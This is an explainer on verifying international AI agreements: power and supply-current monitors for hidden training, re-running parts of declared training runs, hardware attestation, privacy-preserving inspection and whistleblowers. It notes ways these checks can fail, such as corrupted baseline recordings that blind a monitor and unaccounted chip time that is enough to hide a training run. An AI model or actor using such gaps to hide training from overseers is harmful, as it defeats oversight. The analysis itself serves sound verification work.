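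The sensor belongs to the verifier, which matters because an operator could falsify readings that come from the chip's own software. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) relied on such readings. Its method was 98% accurate across nine types of chip, but it caught only 43% of cases that used the hardest disguise to detect.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor on one H200. The monitor was trained to recognize permitted work and flag everything else, so Kimpson did not have to guess how someone might cheat. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the work being monitored used a tiny model,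 with 168 million weights. The monitor also needs honest recordings of permitted work, because corrupt ones can make it miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed.

At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour, or one every second. A large training run would probably set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, so a verifier could ignore isolated alarms, but neither trial tested this.

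A sensor on the whole building would be much simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular pulse that training produces in a facility's total power use. It relies on mathematical models of different computing workloads, so the idea still needs a trial in a working data centre.

### Checking the developer's records

Verifiers could also require developers to keep records of their training runs, then repeat part of the training to check those records. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), building on earlier methods for proving who had trained a model.

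1. During training, the developer saves regular snapshots of the model's weights and records the data and settings it used between them.
2. It sends the verifier a hash of each record straight away. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but any later change to the file would produce a different code.
3. The verifier chooses some intervals between snapshots at random.
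4. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training in those intervals and checks that it arrives at the next snapshot.
5. The verifier adds up the chip time that the confirmed work explains and compares it with the total available.

Researchers call the last step compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 40,000 of the chips from the earlier example, which provide 86.4 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the verifier can confirm how 80% of that time was used, the remaining 17.3 million chip-hours would be enough for a hidden training run of 2.5×10^25 operations. That is below a limit of 10^26, but two years later it would be more than enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today. The verifier would then have to account for about 91% of the chip time.

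Random sampling makes checking practical. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting the false reporting, however many records there were.

Repeating the work exactly is hard because large training systems perform many calculations at once, and small differences in order and rounding change the result. Engineers can force the results to match, but *OVIG* (2026) warns that this can raise the cost or alter the training itself. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove mathematically, without revealing the data, that it did the training as declared, but they are still too expensive for routine use on large models.

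*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a smaller prototype that repeats chosen parts of fine-tuning in a protected area of a processor. *AIBoMGen* (2026), another small prototype, produces signed records of the data and model in a training job. The platform that runs the job holds the only signing key, so a verifier who distrusts the platform has little reason to trust the signature.

### Building the checks into hardware

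With hardware-based attestation, a chip would produce signed evidence about the program it is running. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected mode that can do this on a small scale. In April 2026, Ansari reported that such modes did not yet cover the many chips that must work together in a frontier training run. Security researchers have also repeatedly found ways into similar protected areas on ordinary processors.

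A chip could also count its own operations. Current chips have counters, but manufacturers designed them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work began now, that point would come between 2032 and 2034. By then, if training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, training a model to a given level of ability would take at least 400 times less computation than it does now.

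*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a separate guard processor on or beside the chip, which could let verifiers adapt existing equipment. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Ansari's April 2026 review still listed the idea among those without a working prototype.

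Lucid Computing, which sells verification technology, plans to test several methods together in an 18-month trial. According to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the system will run on 16 H100s at a government-funded institute whose own security team will try to defeat it. The company has promised to publish failures as well as successes. It concedes that the system will not be "treaty-grade" and that nobody has solved how to scale it to 100,000 chips.

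### Keeping secrets during an inspection

A verifier needs enough access to detect violations, but full access could let them steal the model. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that every increase in assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and that limiting this exposure always leaves more uncertainty.

One partial solution is to let the verifier get an answer without seeing the data behind it. According to Lawfare, one side can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, with evidence that it used the right program and data. For example, the program could report whether a training run exceeded a limit without revealing the training method.

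Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to collect evidence in this way. It would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, while the developer kept the full data. When the verifier challenged a hash, the developer would submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it and release only the outcome. The developer could watch the line to the verifier to make sure nothing else passed along it. The designers expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have not built one. The device would make it difficult to carry the results of secret work out of a monitored site, but it would not address hidden sites.

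AI verifiers face much the same problem as arms-control experts who try to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. According to the working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, arms-control experts have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The draft therefore proposes that each side use its own processors and check the other's output, with both sides inspecting only simple parts such as optical cables. Nobody has yet tested the complete system.

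Ansari draws a more encouraging lesson from nuclear inspections, where seals don't have to be unbreakable as long as a broken one is obvious. AI hardware could meet a similar standard, but governments would have to agree beforehand how to investigate a tamper alarm that might have been caused by a fault.

Governments would also have to agree on how much uncertainty to accept. War on the Rocks makes this point about the 1963 dispute over nuclear inspections, since neither side's proposed number of inspections came from a technical expert. Engineers can calculate what a developer could do with 9% of its chip time, but they cannot decide whether a rival should tolerate the risk.

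### What only people can report

Insiders can reveal things that sensors miss, such as an order to skip a safety test. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three use features built into chips, taps on network cables, and physical sensors. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are relatively simple and have precedents, so governments could set them up soon.

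Nobody knows how well whistleblowers would expose violations. A secret project may need many people, any of whom could report it, but the company can choose its most loyal staff. A government that backs the project can also threaten witnesses or prepare them for interviews. Whistleblowers therefore offer more protection against a company that deceives its own government than against a government that cheats.

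Evidence from staff matters most for checking safeguards. An inspector can see whether a test network is isolated on the day of the visit, but only staff know whether it stayed isolated. Hardware could eventually prove that a company is running the same model that evaluators tested, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist tampering by a well-resourced state. Even reliable proof would not make up for flaws in the evaluators' test.

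### Which promises could states check?

Some promises are almost impossible to check with any of these methods. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify some agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions falls into this category. MIRI's proposed ban on research into better training methods would also be hard to check, because a few people can do such research with small experiments.

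| Promise | Evidence another country could use | When it could rely on that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centres and their chips | Sales records, satellite images, inspectors' counts | Now, if inspectors can enter; hidden sites remain possible |
| Warn others when a model escapes | Traces in the victim's systems, whistleblowers | Now, if the victim notices; otherwise the promise rests on trust |
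| Isolate dangerous tests and protect model weights | Inspections, interviews | Now, for the day of the visit; trust between visits |
| Announce training runs above a threshold | Chip counts, power sensors, partial re-running | Rough checks now; strong ones need years of engineering |
| Release only the model that evaluators tested | Hardware attestation | After years of engineering |
| Stop research into more efficient training | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Mostly trust |
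| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Intelligence | Mostly trust |

A promise to announce large training runs is the best place to start for rivals who want to go beyond incident warnings. Neither side would have to stop training, so missing one run would do less harm than it would under a ban. Inspectors could begin with chip counts and power records, then add sensors and partial re-running of training as trials showed that these worked in full-sized data centres. A cap on training would need those stronger checks from the beginning, because a state that obeyed it could fall behind one that secretly broke it.
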